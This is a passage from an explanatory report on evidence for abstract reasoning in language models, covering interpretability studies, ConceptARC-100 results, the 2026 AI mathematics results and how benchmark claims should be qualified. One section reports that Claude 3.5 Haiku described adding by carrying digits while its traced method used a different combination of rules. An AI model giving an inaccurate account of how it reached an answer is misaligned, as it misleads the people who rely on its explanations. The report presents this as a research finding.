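3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished row, and produce "ks".

To test this account, the researchers wrote a second problem with the rule ABB: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". Its answer is also "ks". If activations copied from this problem into the first one stand for particular tokens, the answer should stay "ks". If they stand for roles, the model should treat the first problem as ABB and move towards "ixe".

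Copying shifted the model's preference towards "ixe" when it was done in the early layers at the third item of each example, or in the middle layers at the end of the sequence, as the three-stage account predicts. The researchers measured the size of this shift, which is not the same as how often the model's answer changed. When they switched off heads, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, whereas switching off other heads did little until almost none were left.

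The marks were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carried some information about the tokens. But a classifier trained to identify the rule on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model they tested, but the evidence was weak in the older GPT-2 models, which also did badly at the task. Taylor Webb, whose study of GPT-3 began the dispute over letter-string analogies, worked on both Yang's study and the one with small networks. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides separate support by tracing the three stages in three model families.

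Wessel also found that the mechanism was working before the models became accurate. With only one example, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel copied in activations from a run with a different number of examples. The low score therefore understated what the rest of the network could do once it had a clear signal of the rule.

These results are evidence against the view that models only reproduce associations between words, since the tokens were random and had no useful associations. They show much less about general reasoning. When Yang and colleagues tested letter-string analogies and verbal analogies about synonyms and opposites, they found the same three stages, but not always the same heads. The heads that mattered for the ABA task tended to matter for letter strings too, but the correlations for verbal analogies were lower and sometimes negative. The model seems to have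 several mechanisms that share a similar design but are at least partly separate.

### Addition by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a general method of doing arithmetic in four open models and found a different mechanism. Arithmetic seems an even better place to look for a general rule because the method taught in schools works for numbers of any length.

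Researchers copied activations from one arithmetic problem, such as 21 + 17, into the model's processing of another, such as 226 − 68, to find the parts of the network that affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads brought information about the numbers together at the end of the problem, and neurons in the later layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

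Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. If another neuron boosts results between 140 and 165, and a third boosts numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three, so it gets the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, the relevant neurons were usually present but contributed slightly too little to the right answer.

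Each rule covers many problems, so this is not memorisation of individual sums. But if a neuron's rule is that numbers ending in 7 and 5 add up to a number ending in 2, it is right in base 10 and wrong in base 9, where 7 + 5 is 13. Rules like this would explain why GPT-4 did so badly at addition in base 9, though nobody outside OpenAI can check its neurons.

The models in this study treated a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it difficult to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model reading each digit separately might use a different method. They chose the pattern categories themselves, so they could have mistaken an unfamiliar algorithm for a collection of rules.

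### The method a model describes

Lindsey and colleagues found a tidier combination of rules when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum as near 92. Another computed only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

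When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and had learned to do addition separately, so its explanation did not have to match its method. The rules models state for grid puzzles could also differ from the methods they use to solve them.

The model gave its false explanation after its answer, so this example doesn't show that written reasoning never matters. A model that writes down the digits for each column of a sum and uses them in the next step can follow the school method, even if it does each small step by a memorised rule. The experiments in this section mostly trace how a model produces a single token, but today's reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

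The rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted times, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it predicted the year. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

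A model can therefore apply a narrow rule in many contexts. The rule for 6 and 9 doesn't handle carrying, but the model uses it for sums, dates and citations. This is a modest case of abstract reasoning, which we would miss if we described the model as either reasoning abstractly or using a set of separate tricks.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method traces a simplified copy of the network, so they check their findings by altering the original. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. These examples prove that the mechanisms exist but don't show how common they are.

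### Does a concept survive a change of format?

The ABA experiments changed the tokens but not the layout. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the layout in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They gave four open models examples of seven relations, such as opposites, causes and plurals. The questions were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice.

The researchers first found the attention heads that most affected the answers and added up those heads' outputs. Other researchers had called such a sum a function vector and often treated it as the model's representation of the concept. But for the same relation, the function vector from open-ended questions was almost unrelated to the one from multiple-choice questions.

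The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs stayed similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They found some and called the sum of their outputs a concept vector. These heads were mostly different from the heads found earlier, with at most four shared between the two top-20 lists in any model.

To compare the two, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The model favoured the French translation and assigned "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added a vector for "opposite" to its activations. The table shows which word or symbol gained most.

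| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French opposite, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The concept vector carried the idea of an opposite from one format to another, while the function vector also carried over the language or the punctuation. But across all the relations, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. The model has an abstract representation of opposites, but it relies mainly on representations tied to the format.

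This complicates the findings about the ABA task. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86. A mechanism could therefore work the same way regardless of which tokens fill the roles and still depend on how the problem is laid out. Testing the ABA rules as multiple-choice questions would help settle whether these heads depend on layout.

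An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found no representation of "previous" or "next" that was shared across tasks. Llama 3.1 70B was 98% accurate at naming the item before or after another in a familiar list, such as the days of the week. But it represented "next" differently in familiar lists, in rows of symbols and in letter-string puzzles. Its accuracy on the letter-string puzzles fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero when the researchers moved ten or more letters of the alphabet. These failures may be related to the lack of a shared representation, but the study used only 20 puzzles for each alphabet and could have missed a representation with a more complicated form.

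The same study found that the model sometimes represented the right relation and still gave a wrong answer. So a wrong answer about opposites, for instance, doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise that the question is about opposites.

### Sixteen hundred new grid puzzles

Grid puzzles let researchers compare answers and internal representations on a larger scale. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an operation. For example, the program might place objects in and around a box, select those inside, and recolour them. They used it to build ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all.

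Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Someone who had not been told the intended concepts identified them in about 97% of the puzzles.

The researchers tested eight open reasoning models three times each. The table gives the results for the best three, along with each model's scores on an easy and a hard concept.

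| Model | All test grids | "Center" | "Count" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 80.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 79.9% | 16.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or solved no grids, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes had been unrelated to one another, it would have done so in about 1%. In about 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids and failed others, so a single correct grid is weak evidence that it had a rule that works every time.

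Some failures may be slips, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Faulty puzzles explain few of them, since in 69% of the puzzles each test grid was solved by at least one model. After training on 24 examples of each puzzle, a network with only 18 million parameters completed 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any language model. It had eight times as many examples as the language models, so the comparison isn't equal, but it shows that a small specialised system can apply these rules consistently.

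Mondorf and colleagues then read the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had seen the examples. For each puzzle, they asked how often another puzzle with the same label had more similar activations than a puzzle with a different label. Guessing would give 50%. In the layer where the operation mattered most, the figures were:

| Label the puzzles share | Closer than a puzzle with another label |
|---|---|
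| Operation, such as recolour, move or remove | 73.4% |
| Intended concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

Early layers grouped the puzzles mainly by layout, and later layers grouped them mainly by operation. Visual similarity explains little of the later grouping. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%.

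The model had therefore formed a category that covers many different rules and scenes, though not the one the designers had in mind. That isn't necessarily a defect, since a person solving the puzzles might also find it useful to group all the recolouring tasks together. But if the model mostly represents "inside and outside" puzzles as puzzles about recolouring, a high score on them would be weak evidence that it has a general idea of containment.

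Mondorf and colleagues only read activations in this part of the study, and they point out that they have not shown that the model uses the grouping. They suggest shifting a puzzle's activations from one group towards another to see whether the model changes the operation it performs.

### From one mechanism to a general ability

An abstract mechanism is evidence about the range of problems on which researchers have tested it. The heads in Llama work for arbitrary tokens in one layout, and its concept vector for opposites works across three formats. Neither result shows that reasoning in mathematics carries over to law. To establish that, researchers would need to find components that do the same job in both domains and show that altering them changes the reasoning in both.

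Failing to find such components would be weaker evidence against a general ability, because current methods miss a great deal and a model might use different components to carry out a general strategy in its written reasoning.

GPT-2 showed little sign of the symbolic heads found in larger models, so the leading models may contain mechanisms that the models in these studies lack. Most of this research uses small or open models because the experiments require access to the activations. Outside researchers don't have that access to the leading closed models, so they have to judge those models mainly by their answers.

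## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show about reasoning in general?

Leading models' most impressive answers so far are mathematical proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Four larger announcements followed within six months.

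On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems. One result is a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can.

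On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions by OpenAI's count and another 27% solved special cases. They rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

The last announcement concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and states where the zeta function equals zero. Those zeros determine how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the standard estimate. One of the October results had limited the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, those limits are about 100 trillion and about 100 million. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Williams reports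 that the next day independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

### Triangles in many colours

One of the August results concerns how many points you can draw if you join every pair with a line in one of $k$ colours and avoid any triangle whose sides are all the same colour. With two colours, this is possible for five points but not for six. Every number of colours has such a limit, and mathematicians wanted to know how fast it grows as $k$ increases.

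A simple construction doubles the number of points with each new colour. It takes two copies of a colouring that has no single-coloured triangle and joins every point in one copy to every point in the other using the new colour. A triangle within one copy still has more than one colour, and a triangle that spans both copies has two sides in the new colour and one in an old colour. This gives $2^k$ points for $k$ colours. Mathematicians had raised the 2 to a little over 3, and they knew that the maximum number of points grows no faster than roughly $k!$, but the gap between those rates is enormous.

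OpenAI's Astra model proved that the limit eventually outgrows $c^k$ for every fixed number $c$. A computer search through colourings could not have settled this, because a search covers only finitely many values of $k$, the number of colours, and the proof had to show that suitable colourings exist however large $k$ gets. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

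### What novelty rules out

If a problem has no published answer, a model can't solve it by remembering one. But a problem described as "open" sometimes has a published answer that the people asking don't know about. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians then pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*.

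The model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof may also have been trained on unpublished work on the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on it with Alpöge, had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Leaked drafts could not explain hundreds of results in other areas, though, so recall of finished answers cannot plausibly explain all the results.

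At least three of the 2026 results appear to have relied mainly on existing ideas. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another of the August proofs, about packing balls in many dimensions, relied on an argument from a different 2016 paper, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Scientific American attributes the successes to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than to any profound leap. The October result on the zeta function looks similar. Leech and colleagues note that its paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

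Combining old ideas can still require abstract reasoning. To combine two papers, a system has to recognise that a method works for objects its inventors never considered. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result on groups "creative and at the same time elementary". It is less clear whether models can invent new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. Alpöge and Claude's proof may contain one of these, but Williams wrote in November that it was too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

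If a result is new, the model can't have recalled it, but its skill may still be confined to mathematics. Deep Blue won from chess positions that had never occurred before, though it could only play chess. A system could likewise reason about groups and primes in a fully abstract way, without memorised answers or shortcuts, and be useless at everything else.

### Which claims the results establish

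It is now beyond reasonable doubt that models have solved certain mathematical problems. This is the first of the four claims distinguished earlier. The others are that a model is reliable across the domain, that it uses abstract rules there, and that it has a general reasoning ability.

The second is not established. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, a figure the company had not released in August. This supplies part of the failure rate that Marcus wanted to know. The 372 results are about 9% of those problems, and the full solutions are about 6%. Solving 6% of problems that had defeated professional mathematicians is extraordinary, but it doesn't show how often the model would get ordinary research problems right.

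In June, several systems attempted the same ten research problems in First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians, and experts graded the answers. The best system solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The graders also had to sort through a great deal of worthless material from the systems. Newer models would presumably do better.

The third claim has strong support. The proof about coloured triangles works for any number of colours, and no step in a proof that Lean accepts can depend on an association between words. Only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean certificate when they came out, but that is more than 150 results. However, the certificate covers only the finished proof, and a system could reach a valid proof by making many careless attempts and discarding the bad ones. The results therefore show that the system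 as a whole, including any checks it runs on its own work, can find and apply abstract rules.

The fourth claim needs evidence from outside mathematics.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Models might be good at only one part of mathematics. In August Gowers considered whether they are especially good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. They had also proved difficult theorems, but almost all their solutions to famous problems were counterexamples, including those for the unit distance conjecture and the questions about non-sofic groups and coloured triangles.

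Counterexamples are surprisingly hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain size $N$ is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that, for every $N$, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov found an $N$ for which that claim fails, which makes it a counterexample by the obvious definition, yet mathematicians would call his result a theorem. Gowers explains that Vinogradov would have concentrated on showing that an arbitrary large odd number is the sum of three primes, and the value of $N$ would have been an afterthought. Whether a result counts as a counterexample therefore depends on which part of the proof was difficult, and the logical form of the statement doesn't show that.

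Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples and the rest as general proofs. The general proofs include some disproofs of universal statements, which others might call counterexamples, so the percentage depends on the definition. Even if it were twice as high, most of the results would still be proofs, and the Riemann hypothesis result is a proof by any definition.

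The famous problems of early 2026 may have given a misleading impression because of how people choose what to work on. If most experts believe a conjecture, they spend their time trying to prove it. A model that looks for a counterexample then has less competition, and its successes are the ones that get news coverage.

### A written record and a way to check answers

In January 2026, before any of these announcements, Chollet and colleagues cited the gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in support of their two conditions for success. The conditions are that training text covers the subject and that a program can check the answers.

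Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Mathematicians have published their arguments in detail for centuries, and whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Checking also helps at two stages. In training, it lets developers reward correct work on a huge scale. When the system later attacks a new problem, it lets the system throw away its failures. Suppose only one attempt in 200 succeeds. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

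$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.99$$

and a proof checker can find the attempt that worked. A thousand attempts at a legal strategy would leave a lawyer with a thousand plausible documents and no quick way to choose among them.

Research mathematics meets the second condition less neatly than competition problems, whose answer is often a single number. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Lean removes much of the need for that review, but somebody has to translate the proof into Lean and confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Models now do much of the translating. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematics has become easier to check partly because models have become better at it, and something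 similar could happen in other fields where people can state precisely what they want, such as software.

Some tests of research ability include only checkable problems. For example, the open-problems version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is limited to problems whose solutions a program can verify. A high score on it would be impressive, but current models do best on problems that can be checked this way.

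If these two conditions explain the successes, a system without general ability would also be likely to succeed at mathematics. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, no matter how hard people find the problems.

### One agent, ten thousand agents or a mathematician

A proof is evidence about whatever produced it, which might be a single agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) or something much larger.

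| Result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | A general-purpose OpenAI model |
| Ten problems, August | An internal version of Astra, with about $2,000 of computing in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents running a newer OpenAI model, after 88 hours |
| Most of the 372 results, October | One agent and one prompt for each result |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge and Claude together |

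AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a more specialised system. A language model proposes changes to computer programs, and the system keeps the programs that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. These results are good evidence that the search method works, but little evidence about whether the language model could reason without the scoring program.

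eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model behind the May result was not trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search through proof strategies. That makes the result more relevant to general ability. But "general-purpose" only describes a model's intended use. Such a model may still have trained heavily on mathematics, and its proofs may depend on that training.

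The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence about any single run of the model, since one success among thousands of agents could happen even if each had only a tiny chance of succeeding. The October results are stronger evidence on this point because most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. The result on the zeta function, however, did not come from the standard procedure.

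Even a single agent may combine several models. Howlett explains that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro uses some models to check the work of others and prompt them to continue. It solved four or five of the First Proof problems. The university system that solved six or seven was built around the same ChatGPT model but could also query Claude and Gemini when it got stuck.

Some of the reasoning behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was Alpöge's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started with a simpler setting and steered the work towards one in which he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member simply challenged Claude to try the problem.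 Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The two attempts may have used different models, so comparing them can't show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed. The proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but nobody has shown that the model could have done it alone.

### The same models outside mathematics

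The most direct test of general ability would be to give the model that found the proofs a task that little has been written about and whose answers can't be checked automatically. Outsiders could not run this test when OpenAI published the September and October results, because OpenAI had not released the model that produced them.

Astra's results can be compared across two domains. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. It went on to master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, at least when its harness preserved its reasoning. There is no library of papers on how to win those games, so Astra's success there is harder to attribute to coverage of the literature than its success in mathematics. The two domains share almost no subject matter, but both have exact rules and a definite goal, so the comparison doesn't test problems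 in which someone must first decide what a good answer would be.

Practical work is often like that. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores found that the models that were relatively strong at the hardest mathematics were relatively weak at office work and other computer tasks. The analysis covered older models, and models may have improved at both since then, but it is still a reason to measure practical ability separately. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding. The difficulty would be that the couple may not know what they want, their guests may change their minds, and no program can verify the plan. It would not be a lack of training data, since advice about weddings is plentiful.

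### The case for general ability and the case against it

The breadth of the results is one good argument that they indicate general ability. One model made progress on open problems in most areas of mathematics, usually with one prompt and a few hours of computing, whereas a specialist in number theory may be unable to follow a paper on quantum complexity. The model probably relied on methods that suit many problems, such as borrowing a tool from another field or abandoning an approach that isn't working, rather than a separate trick for each. Such methods are useful outside mathematics too. The small model that learned to guess and check on grid puzzles, and then did so on competition problems, shows that such habits can transfer. Astra's efficient play suggests that they also transfer in leading models.

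Those who disagree accept nearly all of this, but argue that the methods may be broad within mathematics and still depend on a rich literature and reliable feedback. Guessing and backtracking work well when errors show up quickly, but in many practical decisions they take years to appear or never do. On this view, models have a powerful ability to reason about formal subjects, and the results of 2026 are just what that ability would produce.

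The astrophysicist Adam Frank makes a simpler version of this argument in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He compares mathematics to chess, since both have formal rules, and argues that success in mathematics has limited implications for sciences that depend on the physical world. The comparison understates what the proofs required. A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician can take infinitely many valid steps, and the rules of logic don't show which ones will help prove a theorem. Frank is right that AI can't work out in advance what a new experiment will reveal, but people can't either. The limit comes from the available information, so it isn't evidence that the models' reasoning is narrow.

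The strongest case against general ability rests on coverage and feedback, and the mathematical results don't refute it. The breadth of the October results still makes a general ability somewhat more likely, because a system with one would very likely show such breadth, while a narrower system might have excelled in only a few areas.

Surprise is a poor guide to how much the results should change anyone's mind about whether models have a general ability. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Suppose the chance was 12% if the leading models had a general ability and 8% if they did not. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would also have forecast 10%, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have raised their probability of general ability only from 50% to 60%.

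## How should a claim about a model's reasoning be limited?

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized the names his colleagues gave their programs. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and may fool himself before he fools anyone else. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. He thought a duller name describing its search method would have prevented a lot of needless excitement.

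Hopeful names now appear more often on tests and products. A model that scores 90% on a "reasoning benchmark" sounds like a model that reasons, and companies sell "reasoning models". McDermott's remedy of replacing the hopeful name with a description of what the system did, then seeing how much of the claim is left, still works. Ilić and Gignac were similarly careful when they acknowledged that their general factor might measure achievement.

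### What a claim should specify

To check a claim about a model's reasoning, readers need to know which system produced the result and when, what tasks it attempted, how often it succeeded, and which other explanations were tested.

A claim about a model's reasoning should name the harness, reasoning effort and tools as well as the model, because changing any of them can change the score. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another on the same ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.4 lost about ten points on scrambled-alphabet analogies when researchers turned its reasoning effort down. Tools can matter even more. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models worked through deep circuits, which require long chains of dependent steps, and got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could write and run code.

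A claim should also state the range of tasks tested and how they were chosen. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

Reliability needs a number and a definition of success. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the ConceptARC-100 puzzles and all ten grids in 23.2%. Either figure could appear in a headline as the share of puzzles it "solved". Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model solves 50 problems out of 50, picked at random, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, because a model that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of such a run:

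$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$$

It is useful to list the rival explanations that would have produced the same score, such as remembered answers, a shortcut, or help from the harness, and just as useful to note which of them nobody tested.

The date matters because results quickly become outdated. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the next model, released in September 2026, scored 62.7%.

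### Matching the evidence to the claim

The four things that people may mean when they write that a model "can reason" each need their own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It solved these problems | Answers that others can check, a search for earlier solutions, and the number of attempts | Someone finds the answer in the literature |
| It is reliable in this domain | Problems chosen by a stated rule before the test, and the failure rate | Frequent failures on ordinary problems |
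| It uses abstract rules in this domain | Scores that hold up when names, numbers or layout change, and ideally a matching internal mechanism | A large drop on versions that people find no harder |
| It has a general reasoning ability | Success in several domains named in advance, for which developers did not train it | Success only where practice and automatic checks are plentiful |

More evidence for one claim does not by itself support a stronger one. If a model solved a thousand more competition problems, we would be more certain that it can solve them reliably, but about as uncertain as before about its ability to judge a legal dispute.

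The evidence for a general ability is the hardest to get, because outsiders rarely know what a leading model was trained on. Developers, who do know, could publish a list of domains they left out of training, along with the model's scores in those domains.

### Does the test measure reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. To check how seriously researchers take it, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of these benchmarks.

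| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered ideas that researchers disagree about. The percentages are somewhat rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review stops in 2024 and omits tests that companies published outside the main conferences, so it doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3.

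Bean and colleagues illustrate the check with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. Its creators wrote that the problems need basic arithmetic, reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model could reason correctly and still get an answer wrong by multiplying incorrectly. Bean and colleagues suggest having the model give an expression, such as 12 × 37, and having the scoring program calculate the result. They would also reword the questions to see whether the answers change, and keep some questions secret. Models did much worse on a newly written set of similar questions, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for "measuring performance on grade school maths questions". They don't extend this conclusion to logical reasoning, which would need a separate argument.

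Construct validity can also be checked statistically, since tests that all measure reasoning should agree with one another more than with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. In a comparison of reasoning, reading comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a scoring format (coefficient 0.275) than if they shared a subject (0.138). Much of the format effect came from tests in which another language model grades the answers.

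A good score on a reasoning benchmark is evidence that a model is good in general, and much weaker evidence that it is good at reasoning in particular. These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, though. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for some models being better at everything, which would make scores on even two valid tests correlate.

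Sometimes a test's name misdescribes what it measures. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning and report the higher BBQ score as progress on bias.

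### Methods from the study of babies and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask their subjects to explain an answer, so they have become good at distrusting the obvious explanation. In a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Melanie Mitchell urged AI researchers to borrow their methods. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles:

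1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A baby, a monkey and a robot may all seem to be smiling, but in the monkey the expression means terror, and the robot is running a program.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other ways the subject could have succeeded. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans.
3. Vary the test. Mitchell's own example is the scrambled alphabet that she and Lewis gave to GPT-3 and its successors.
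4. Find out how the subject does it. Many young children can count aloud before they know that the words stand for quantities.
5. Separate performance from competence. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later psychologists suggested that infants may know this but forget the toy, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it.
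6. Study the failures, and publish results that disappoint you. GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer, which is a trace of its training to predict text.

Mitchell's longest example concerns control experiments. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden shape with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. A second shape helped by pushing it up, and a third hindered by pushing it down. Almost all the infants reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill in the helpful scenes. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that subtle changes to the 2012 scenes had hidden the climber's goal from the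 infants. In 2024 a trial in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The argument over GPT-3 and analogies followed a similar course, but a model may have been replaced several times before anyone finishes the control experiments. Psychologists don't have this problem, since babies changed little between 2007 and 2024. This is a practical reason to record the model's exact version and settings, and to save its outputs.

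### Negative claims need the same care

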